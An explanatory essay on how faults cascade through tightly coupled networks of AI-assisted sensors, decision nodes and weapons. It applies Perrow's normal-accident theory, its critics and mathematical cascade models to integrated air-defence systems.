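# How failures spread through tightly coupled networks of AI-driven sensors and effectors

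## What makes a network of sensors and effectors prone to spreading failure?

Many modern systems, such as air-defence batteries, electronic stock exchanges, power grids and fleets of driverless taxis, measure the world and act on it within seconds, with little human involvement. Their sensors, such as radars and cameras, take measurements. Their decision nodes, which are programs or people, decide how to respond. Their effectors, such as missile launchers, brakes and power-line switches, carry out those decisions. A fault in one part of such a network can stay where it started or spread through the whole, depending on how the parts connect, how alike they are, and how much time people have to step in.

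### From one chain to a network

In a simple air defence system, a radar detects an object and measures its position and speed. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, labels the object as a missile, a drone or a friendly aircraft. If the label is hostile, the decision node orders a launch, and an interceptor (a missile that destroys other missiles) flies at the target. An error at any step causes a wrong launch or a missing one. That can kill people, but when one radar feeds one launcher, the damage is limited to what that launcher can do.

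Armies now join these chains together. The U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* describes the principle behind the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) as "any sensor, best weapon". Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, advertises on its product page, *Integrated Battle Command System*, that the system connects sensors and effectors "never designed to work together". Army Recognition's *US Army Integrated Battle Command System test intercepts two cruise missiles* reports that the software produces a common track of each target, designates available launchers, recommends an interceptor and sends the engagement order over the network. The U.S. Army reports that soldiers using IBCS tracked, identified and shot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles in a test on October 2, 2025.

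If a hill hides a low-flying missile from one radar, another radar in the network can fill in. But a false track can now also reach launchers that previously had no connection to the radar that produced it.

AI is moving into the place in the chain that soldiers occupied in the October test. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon wants AI to reduce the confusion of missile defence. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of that story, *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), gives the specifications. The system is to combine radar data, satellite images, live video and intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence rating. It must produce a result within five seconds of receiving new data, and preferably within two. Its output can go to a human analyst or straight into automated command systems. Ukraine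 is already fielding a related AI-based system, Nexus from the Dutch company Intelic, which links radars and air defences from different makers (24 Канал, *Збиватимуть за секунди*, 2026, citing Reuters).

### Three routes from one fault to many

In a cascade, the failure of one part causes the next part to fail. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts how an oxygen tank explosion on Apollo 13 led to a rapid series of electrical failures. The astronauts and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the source, even though the crew had heard the bang. An air-defence cascade might start with a broken communications relay. The launchers that rely on it drop out, and neighbouring batteries fire more to cover the gap until they run out of missiles.

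A common-cause failure looks similar because many parts stop working, but no part brings down another. Scharre's example is the first Pacific deployment of the F-22 fighter, when eight aircraft crossed the international date line and all their onboard computer systems shut down. Each aircraft ran the same software and met the same condition, so they would have failed even if they had flown a week apart with their radios off. The equivalent in the air-defence network is ten sites running the same classifier, which mislabels a new type of aircraft.

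In a feedback loop, an output comes back as an input and can strengthen itself. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions Wikipedia editing bots that ended up countering each other's edits. Each bot was working properly, but its edits gave the other more to do. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes more generally that accidents can come from components that all work but interact unsafely. Suppose one battery's interceptors show up on a second battery's radar as incoming missiles. The second battery fires, its interceptors appear as missiles on the first battery's radar, and each launch triggers another.

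These kinds of failure need different remedies. Cutting the connections between parts can stop a cascade, but it would not have helped the F-22s, and neither would a spare computer running the same software. A feedback loop may need only a delay or a cap somewhere in the loop.

Real accidents often combine a common cause with a cascade. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one earthquake cut the grid power and sent waves of more than 40 feet over 30-foot flood walls, which knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. The earthquake was the common cause of these failures (Scharre uses the engineers' near-synonym, "common-mode failure"). The loss of power then started a cascade by stopping the pumps, which caused the reactors to overheat.

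### What AI changes

None of the Apollo, F-22 or Fukushima failures involved machine learning. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of ordinary software code, which rigorous testing can reduce to between 0.1 and 0.5. AI makes several parts of this existing problem worse.

One reason is that learned classifiers are hard to inspect. A neural network learns its categories from large numbers of examples, so there is no written rule that an engineer can read and correct. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which networks that normally recognised objects about as well as people identified images of static and wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Such images are rare outside a laboratory, and the networks of 2015 are long out of date. The experiment is still relevant to network design because it shows that a classifier can be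 wrong in ways no person would predict. Its confidence score may not reveal the error, which is a problem for any decision node that uses the score to decide whether to act.

The second change, and probably the larger one, is that an operator can install the same model at every node, so a flaw at one node is a flaw at all of them. Scharre notes that people, by contrast, are idiosyncratic, and thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He therefore tells militaries to add up the damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together, instead of judging each weapon alone.

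Speed also makes a network prone to spreading failure. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, whether people can intervene in time depends on the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how visible the system's state is, how much attention the operators pay, and whether they can correct the problem once they find it. Automation tends to shorten the delay. It also tends to give operators fewer reasons to act, so they pay less attention and lose practice.

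Scharre compares two anti-radar weapons to show how much the time before correction matters. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy circles over a wide area searching for radars and can stay up for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flawed targeting program, the Harpy would have far more chances to find something it should not hit. It could still hit only one thing, whereas a hypothetical armed drone with that program and no human approval could continue until it ran out of ammunition.

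### Perrow's grid

Trained operators often fail to understand what is going wrong, and speed is only part of the reason. The standard explanation comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

In Scharre's account, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a necessary valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown it. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Over half of the core melted. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts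 four failures and says the operators could easily have handled each one separately.

Perrow's explanation uses two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, trouble in one stage can turn up in the other, whereas a breakdown in the middle of an assembly line has no surprising effect near the end. Perrow's signs of complexity include parts that sit close together, shared connections, feedback loops, controls that act on each other, and instruments that show the state of the system only indirectly. A networked air-defence crew always relies on such indirect instruments, since it sees a track on a screen and not the aircraft.

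The second property is tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly forces changes in others. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, quotes Perrow's own definition: there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Perrow gives several marks of it, and an interceptor battery has them all:

- Little slack. The battery has only so many missiles and so many trained people.
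- A fixed sequence. The crew must detect and identify before it fires.
- No delay. The incoming missile will not wait for a second opinion.
- Few substitutes. If a part fails, the only replacements are those the designers provided in advance, whereas a loosely coupled system can often make do with whatever is at hand.

Some otherwise similar organisations differ in whether their processes can be delayed. *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book by the US health agency AHRQ, observes that many health care organisations are complex but only hospitals are tightly coupled, because their processes must finish within a certain time once started.

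Crossing the two properties gives a grid with four corners.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: the fault is easy to understand but hard to isolate, and it brings down other parts | Nuclear plant: small faults combine unexpectedly and spread before operators understand them |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: the fault is visible and the work can wait | University: surprises are common, but someone can cover for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision |

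The dam shows that tight coupling is enough for a cascade, even without complexity. Complexity keeps people from foreseeing the cascade or following it once it starts. Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where several small failures interact in a complex, tightly coupled system. Critics dispute his further claim that such accidents are inevitable in these systems.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage, because they need central command and local judgement at the same time. Tight coupling leaves no time to consult, so orders have to come from the top, where people can see the whole system. But complexity can produce odd combinations of faults that only the people nearest the equipment can make sense of. Perrow found no clear way to combine the two kinds of control. In an integrated air-defence network, the crew beside a radar may have good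 reason to doubt a track while the order to fire on it comes from a post many miles away.

A system's position on the grid can change. Perrow writes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were technically feasible. Dulac and colleagues add that controllers work in sectors with carefully limited handovers, and that the space between aircraft leaves time to correct mistakes. They also argue that tight coupling produces interactive complexity, which means the grid's two axes are not fully independent. Placing a system on the grid also takes judgement. Williams and Yampolskiy found coupling so hard to grade that they used only coarse categories.

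Perrow also limited the theory to single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. When computers failed at the start of 2000, the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. Networks like IBCS deliberately remove some of the separation between systems.

### Where AI sits on the grid

Scharre grouped autonomous weapons with nuclear plants as systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. This was partly an argument by analogy, since by Scharre's own account such weapons generally did not exist in 2016. On this view, requiring a person to approve each shot loosens the coupling, because one wrong engagement cannot lead to another without a new decision.

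Maas extended the claim to AI much more broadly. Many AI systems are opaque, and many act at speeds that arguably make them more tightly coupled than a reactor. Maas made an exception for cases where the output passes through a slow human organisation before it takes effect. A program that advises on prison sentences may be badly biased, but a court decides slowly enough for someone to check its advice.

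*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) classifies current AI as complex but loosely coupled, because "few systems pipe models together". It places only future AI in the dangerous category of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Its example is a language model connected to a car's brakes and steering. A screen asking the driver to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling somewhat.

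Much of this disagreement is about what to count as the system. Bianchi and colleagues mostly meant the model, while Maas meant the model plus whatever it is connected to. A classifier is loosely coupled to everything when it runs on a researcher's laptop, but not when it is connected to a launcher. AI in general therefore can't be placed on the grid, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is right to ask for an account of the relevant interactions before anyone applies Perrow's theory to a particular deployment.

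The 2023 observation is also dated. By December 2025, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* listed "strong coupling" as a risk in groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The concern is that similar agents rely on one another even when the others' actions do harm, so bad patterns spread faster. The Pentagon's planned threat-analysis system would draw on half a dozen kinds of data and could pass its conclusions directly to other machines. If those machines act without waiting for a person, the system belongs in the same category as the nuclear plant.

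## Are such accidents inevitable?

If a missile-defence network belongs in the same corner of Perrow's grid as a nuclear plant, his theory implies that the network will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone who builds and runs it does a good job. Sociologists and engineers have argued about this claim since the 1980s, using evidence from reactors, warships, nuclear bombers and conventional military software. Almost none of this evidence involves machine learning, so it is relevant to AI mainly for what it shows about organisations that run fast and dangerous machinery.

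### Perrow's argument

Perrow's encyclopedia entry contains the whole argument in compact form. As premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail.
2. People therefore add safeguards, such as backups and alarms, against the failures they expect.
3. In a complex system, small failures will occasionally interact in a way that nobody expected, which defeats the safeguards and baffles the operators.
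4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.
5. Better management cannot remove the problem, because tight coupling calls for central control while complexity calls for local discretion. Extra safety devices don't solve the problem either, since they add complexity.
6. So a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident of this kind.

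The first four premises show only that an accident can happen. The fifth, which most critics attack, rules out the remedies. Perrow concluded from the argument that if such a system could kill hundreds of people at once, society should abandon it, shrink it, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

### What "inevitable" means

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow writes that the term "normal accident" is "not a statement of frequency". He compares it to death, which is normal even though each of us dies only once.

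An accident can be both inevitable and rare. If a system has a fixed chance p of an accident each year, its chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a yearly chance of one in a thousand, that is about 10% over a century and 95% over 3,000 years. One such network might never fail in the lifetime of anyone who works on it, but a hundred of them, failing independently, would have a 63% chance of at least one accident within ten years.

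The formula assumes that p stays the same. If engineers started with a 1% chance of an accident in the first year and halved it every year after that, the total chance would never exceed 2%, however long the system ran. Perrow allows for something like this, writing that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become simpler or looser. Accidents are therefore inevitable in a system for as long as it stays complex and tightly coupled.

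An accident also needs other conditions to become a catastrophe. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because the other conditions, such as a nearby population with no warning, were missing. Similarly, a launcher that fires at a false track will kill people if an airliner is there, but if the sky is empty it only wastes a missile.

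### The aircraft-carrier reply

Researchers at Berkeley thought Perrow had overlooked the organisations that hardly ever fail. They studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity utility and US Navy aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw on the carriers.

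They argue that a good crew resolves the dilemma by switching between centralized and decentralized control. An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but its flight operations run almost as if everyone had equal rank. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations on seeing something wrong, without asking a superior, and is not punished for a mistaken alarm.

The best numbers are for the arresting gear, the cables that catch an aircraft as it lands. Separate teams set four engines by hand for each aircraft, while as many as a dozen people listen in and check. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 landings on the USS Enterprise, which required about a million settings. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members thought the whole fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. From this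 the researchers estimated about one serious error per million settings.

That estimate is consistent with Perrow's argument. If one setting in a million produces a serious error, a ship has a 37% chance of getting through a million settings without one, so the Enterprise's clean record could be partly luck. A deployment with 40,000 settings has about a 4% chance of at least one serious error, and over enough deployments some ship will lose an aircraft. The carriers do show that a crew can keep the error rate very low for a long time, even though almost all of its members change every forty months.

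Dulac and colleagues object that the carriers were not a fair test of Perrow's argument. The researchers observed them in peacetime, when officers could delay or divert aircraft and cancel flights in bad weather. Air traffic control also has slack, and Rochlin and colleagues themselves noted that controllers stay far from the limits by keeping aircraft five miles apart. If these systems are loosely coupled, their safety supports his argument. Dulac and colleagues also say that the systems are not complex, because the researchers' other writings describe crews with "nearly full knowledge" of the technology. This objection is weaker, because Rochlin and colleagues wrote that nobody, on or off a carrier, could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely.

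The most important difference for weapons is that junior sailors can stop a landing but can't order one, and stopping is nearly always safe. A missile battery under attack has no such safe choice, because holding fire can also kill people.

The findings also may not extend far beyond the flight deck. *Organizing for Reliability*, in which Roberts looks back on the research, concedes that the teams studied were small parts of larger organisations and may not have been representative. The Enterprise, for example, ran aground off San Diego while its landing crews were compiling their record.

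### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the US nuclear arsenal. The arsenal is a hard test of Perrow's theory, because few organisations have had stronger reasons to avoid accidents, or more money and discipline to prevent them.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan (1993) used declassified archives to uncover a series of close calls. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons got lost and flew into the Soviet warning net. Air Force officers tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders. One unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for the bombs on his aircraft. B-52s crashed with thermonuclear weapons aboard, and the crashes disappeared from the official histories.

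According to Perrow, Sagan examined these events through both theories and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also added two causes that Perrow had underplayed: people can handle only so much information, and groups inside an organisation protect their own interests. As a result, training was often ineffective and units failed to learn from accidents.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) question this reading of the archive in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, pointing out that the same close calls could show either how lucky the country was or how well its defences worked. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that several accidents came close to a nuclear explosion and that at least some of the safety systems worked.

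Sagan's evidence is strongest on learning. High-reliability theory requires an organisation to study its failures closely, which is impossible if it has deleted them from its records. The evidence is weaker on whether accidents are inevitable, because we cannot tell from a near miss how close it came to disaster. The day after a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. This was the military's most effective response, and the one Perrow would have recommended.

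### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks both camps are mistaken about what causes accidents. Reliability means that a part does what its specification requires, while safety means that the whole system avoids harm. High-reliability researchers treat the two as the same. Dulac and colleagues, including Leveson, say that even Perrow seems to assume that accidents require broken parts.

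Their counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed even though its legs and software both worked as designed. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a burst of false signals. The programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines.

People who see an accident as a chain of failures try to prevent it with better parts, backups and barriers. Perrow was right that backups can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and partly melted the core. But Dulac and colleagues reply that backups are among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, remove a connection, or shape plugs so that nobody can join the wrong wires. These measures don't add complexity,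 and some reduce it, so Perrow's claim that safety measures only add complexity does not hold in general.

Leveson's alternative, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the conditions that could lead to them. They then ask which person or program must prevent each condition, and what information that person or program relies on. For the lander, one rule would be that the engines must keep running until the craft is on the ground. The software enforced that rule using a signal that the unfolding legs could falsely trigger. In an air-defence network, the rule would be that no launcher fires at a friendly aircraft, and the analyst would ask how each node that can order a launch would detect an incorrect track.

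This approach doesn't require engineers to foresee every sequence of events, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. Still, Dulac and colleagues admit that it is usually impossible to predict all the accident scenarios in a complex system, and that designers choose complexity and tight coupling because these often bring more functions and greater efficiency. Perrow likewise cites Canadian reactors that are reportedly safer than American ones but far less efficient. The two sides are closer than the tone of their dispute suggests, but they still disagree about whether accidents are inevitable in a whole industry or only in particular designs. Leveson has the better case on that point.

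### Can either theory be wrong?

Another complaint is that no evidence could refute Perrow's theory. Leveson and colleagues say that he defines complexity and coupling vaguely, mostly by example. They quote a footnote in which Perrow concedes that he may have placed some systems on the grid based on how often they had accidents. If air traffic control is classed as loosely coupled because it has few accidents, then it cannot count as evidence that loose coupling prevents accidents.

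They also compared the grid with accident records and found a poor match. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner but seldom crash, while mining is low on the grid and has always been dangerous. This mismatch is weaker evidence against Perrow's theory than it seems, because the theory concerns accidents in which small failures interact, and he attributes most mining accidents to simple, preventable failures of one component. A proper test would count only accidents caused by interacting failures.

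Experts disagree about which accidents meet Perrow's criteria for a system accident. Rochlin and colleagues listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as meeting them. Perrow later wrote that neither was a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. A critic can find avoidable mistakes in almost any disaster, so a theory that excludes such cases is hard to disprove.

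The claim that high-reliability organisations avoid accidents is also hard to test, because an organisation can lose the label on the day it has one. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced into a Japanese fishing boat. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, explained that the crew had gone from a high-reliability organisation to a low-reliability one "in a matter of hours".

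### Ding's evidence from military software

Most of this debate concerns what operators do once they have the equipment, but Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) looks at the years before they get it. The US military typically buys software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors write the requirements first and then design, build and test in sequence. The people who will use the software have little say until the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this causes accidents through confusing screens, hazards that nobody discovers, and known hazards that nobody fixes.

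Ding uses process tracing, following one case step by step to see which theory's predicted causes appear in the record. Perrow's theory predicts surprising interactions, the high-reliability researchers' theory predicts poorly prepared crews, and Ding's own theory predicts flaws that someone knew about but that the development process left in place. Ding deliberately chose accidents that other scholars had explained with the two older theories, and drew on declassified documents and interviews with people who built and tested the systems.

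In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Aegis did not display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so sailors had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had pushed for such a display in the 1970s. By Jaffe's account, the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

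The other accidents have similar histories. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, investigators partly blamed its touch-screen steering. The Navy surveyed its crews only afterward, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding links the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 to the same neglect of users.

As a contrast, Ding describes the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, had developed the flight-planning program through repeated trials with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team made several fixes within 12 hours.

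These cases weaken the idea that such accidents are unforeseeable, since somebody had often foreseen the problem but lacked the power to fix it. They do not refute Perrow's argument, however. On the Vincennes, Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have heard about a descending plane. Ding rightly replies that the software should have warned the crew about the change, but Perrow described exactly this kind of accident, in which an odd coincidence makes a harmless feature deadly. Ding also accepts that bad purchasing can leave a military with complex, tightly coupled systems.

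Ding's sample is small and entirely American, with three accidents and one 17-day success. Perrow once complained that investigators who find conditions A and B at an accident never visit the plants that had A and B but no accident. Ding's study has the same gap. If the military typically buys software by the waterfall method, that method also produced systems that had no accidents, and Ding doesn't count them.

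Some safety engineers would reject the remedy as well. Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* rejects as "patently false" the claim that developers of safety-critical software must build something before they know what to build. It also argues for keeping AI out of nuclear command systems altogether, because nobody can give sufficient assurance that AI is safe. Ding concedes that continuous updating may be wrong for nuclear command.

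### Organisations that run AI

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies the lessons from aircraft carriers to AI. High-reliability organisations study near misses, seek several interpretations of an event, and let anyone raise an alarm. Dietterich wants AI systems to work similarly, by watching for anomalies in their own behaviour and sending problems to the people best able to handle them.

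He also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. At 15 public events, face recognition helped police in South Wales find 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91.3% of all matches. A police force can probably tolerate that if someone checks each match, but an officer with a body camera who is facing a person believed to be armed can't check anything. The accuracy figures are old, but the argument depends on how much time people have to catch an error. For a network that fires within seconds, it leads to nearly the same conclusion as Perrow's, that a system should not be built that way if nobody can check its output in time.

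Dietterich's last proposal is harder to accept. He suggests that AI should monitor its human team for overconfidence or complacency and have the power to halt operations. That might work on a flight deck, but in a battle a mistaken halt could be as deadly as a mistaken launch. The monitor would also be one more part that can interact with the others in unexpected ways.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) blame organisations more than complexity. They argue that the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger, Bhopal and Three Mile Island were well known beforehand, and that institutions failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They see the same habits in AI development, including constant rush and a culture of "no bad news". They also criticise developers for treating a model's benchmark scores as proof that the whole system is safe. Their machine-learning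 example is a US health care program that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, which its developers missed even though they had been worried about bias.

Perrow would agree about Challenger and Bhopal, which he never counted as normal accidents. The conflict is over Three Mile Island, his model case. By his own account, three of its four failures had happened before. But someone can know that a valve sometimes sticks without knowing what operators will see when it sticks at the same moment as three other faults. Warnings about single parts count against Perrow only if someone could have worked out the combination from them.

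### What evidence would decide it?

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow: accidents are built into complex, tightly coupled systems | Well-run networks keep failing through combinations of small faults that nobody had flagged | Such networks become steadily safer without becoming simpler or looser |
| High-reliability researchers: good organisations can prevent them | In combat, well-drilled crews have fewer near misses than other crews with the same equipment | The advantage disappears when crews can no longer delay or stop |
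| Leveson: they are failures of control | Analysis before deployment identifies the interactions that later cause trouble | Most accidents come from interactions that careful analysis missed |
| Ding: many begin in software development | Among similar systems, those with early user involvement have fewer accidents | Both kinds of system fail equally often |

Making any of these comparisons would require rating a system's complexity and coupling before it fails, then counting its near misses and hours of safe operation. Civil aviation provides an example of how to collect near misses. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia because of a confusing map and a misunderstanding with air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting programme, but TWA had no such programme. The following year the United States set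 up a national reporting system under NASA that gave pilots and controllers immunity in all but extreme cases. It soon received more than 4,000 reports a year.

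## How does one fault become many?

Perrow's theory explains why small faults combine, but it gives no way to calculate how far the resulting failure will spread. Physicists, sociologists and power engineers have built models to calculate this. The classic models contain no AI. They treat each node, such as a power line or a missile battery, as either working or failed, and they differ mainly in the rule by which one failure causes another.

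### Branching

The simplest model, a branching process, works like a family tree. Each failure causes r others on average, each of those causes r more, and so on. Starting from one fault, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), as long as r is below 1.

If each failure causes r further failures on average, the expected total, including the first failure, is 2 at r = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. When r is 1 or more, this calculation gives an infinite total. If r is above 1, some cascades still die out by chance, but the others keep growing until the network runs out of parts.

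Suppose every air-defence site that accepts a false track passes it to five new sites, and each of those has a one in ten chance of accepting it. Then r, the average number of new sites that each deceived site deceives, is 0.5. If the army lets each site pass tracks to nine new sites and changes nothing else, r rises to 0.9, and the expected number of deceived sites, including the first, rises from two to ten.

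In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) measured r, the average number of outages that follow each outage, using 14 years of records from a large North American electricity utility. They sorted 10,942 automatic line outages by time. An outage after a gap of an hour or more began a new cascade, and one after a shorter gap of more than a minute began a new generation within the same cascade. They found that r was 0.28. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% ended with the first generation and 0.7% reached ten outages or more.

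In cascades that involved bad weather, r was 0.55, compared with 0.13 in the rest. But sorting outages by time doesn't show whether a line failed because another line did or because the same storm blew it down half an hour later. The second is a common-cause failure, so 0.55 probably overstates how much the outages caused one another.

Writing about AI sometimes blurs the same distinction. Under the heading of cascading effects, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) discusses defects in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many applications. But copies of one flawed model can all fail even when r is zero.

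A single value of r also hides large differences between components. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) simulated the loss of every possible pair of lines or transformers in a model of the Polish grid. Of nearly 4.2 million pairs, only 3,170 caused any further outage. Most components never caused another outage, but a few caused many. Once a cascade had begun, further outages were much more likely, because engineers design grids to survive a first loss. An r calculated from everyday faults will therefore be too low for the rare fault that starts a cascade.

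### Sharing a load

When a part fails, other parts often have to take over its work. Suppose ten identical nodes each have a capacity of 100, and the survivors split a failed node's load equally. If each node carries a load of 80, one failure raises the load on the other nine to 88.9 each, and they survive. If each carries 92, the other nine would have to carry 102.2 each, so they all fail. The threshold is 90, because nine nodes at full capacity can carry exactly what ten carry at 90.

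In normal operation, a group running at 89 looks almost the same as one running at 91. A margin that covers one failure may not cover two. At a load of 85, one failure raises the load on the remaining nodes to 94.4, but two at once raise it to 106.3 and bring down the whole group. So a common cause that disables two nodes at once can start a cascade that no single failure would.

The example assumes that nobody can turn work away. At a load of 92, dropping 20 of the 920 units of load would keep the remaining nine working. A power company can do this by cutting off some customers, but an air-defence commander would have to let some targets through.

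Real loads are rarely equal. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models networks in which every pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of routes that pass through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, so α measures the spare capacity. When a node fails, its traffic takes new routes, which may overload other nodes.

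The ten equal nodes above need an α of only about 0.11 to survive one failure. Motter and Lai found that uneven networks can need far more. In networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few hubs had far more links than the other nodes, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes at α = 0.2 disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even at α = 1, with every node able to handle double its normal load, the main connected part shrank by more than 20%. Removing a random node usually did little, since most nodes carried little traffic. Networks with three links per node did not cascade after either kind of removal, even with only 5% spare capacity.

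A command post that processes every track in an air-defence network is like one of those hubs. Some spare capacity at all the other sites may not help much if they can't take over its work.

### Copying the neighbours

In some networks nothing flows, and nodes react to what other nodes do. The sociologist Duncan Watts modelled such networks with fads and new technologies in mind as well as power failures. In his paper *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), a node switches state once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have switched.

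Suppose a program relabels a track as hostile when at least a fifth of the sites it listens to have done so. If it listens to four sites, one mistaken site is enough to switch it, but if it listens to ten, one is only a tenth of them and does not switch it. Watts calls a node "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can switch it, which happens when it has no more than 1/φ neighbours, where φ is the fraction of neighbours needed to switch it.

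A small fault can spread through a large random network only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs all the way through it. Watts showed that this happens when

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z,

where pₖ is the share of nodes with k neighbours, ρₖ is the share of those that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Dividing both sides by z gives the branching condition again. The left side becomes the average number of onward links from a node reached along a random link, counting only vulnerable nodes, and the cascade can grow when that number exceeds 1.

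A network can therefore be safe from large cascades if it has so few links that a fault cannot spread far, or so many that one neighbour's failure has little effect. Large cascades happen between these extremes. Disease, by contrast, spreads more easily when people have more contacts. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives a simplified version in which large cascades are possible only when the threshold φ is below one divided by the average number of neighbours.

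Just inside the upper limit, a network can look safe when it isn't. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with about six neighbours each. Only one shock caused a large cascade, and it spread to almost the whole network. Most shocks stopped at nodes with so many neighbours that one failed neighbour couldn't tip them. Once a fault gets into the vulnerable cluster, though, even the stable nodes can have several failed neighbours, and then they fail too. A network like this could pass hundreds of tests and then collapse after a fault no larger than the others.

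Watts also found that large cascades became possible in more networks when thresholds varied around the same average, because some well-connected nodes were then easy to tip. When the number of neighbours varied, random faults could cause large cascades in fewer networks, because the nodes that one neighbour could tip had few links through which to pass the fault on.

### Two networks that need each other

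A power station may need a computer to control it, while the computer needs electricity from the station. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this with two networks in which each node has one partner in the other network. A node works only while its partner works and while it remains connected to the main cluster of its own network.

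If each node in network A depends on a partner in network B, and vice versa, a failure in A also disables nodes in B. Other nodes in A lose their connection to the main cluster and stop working, which disables their partners. B is wired differently, so it breaks up in different places, and the nodes it loses disable more of A. The damage goes back and forth until no more nodes fail in either network.

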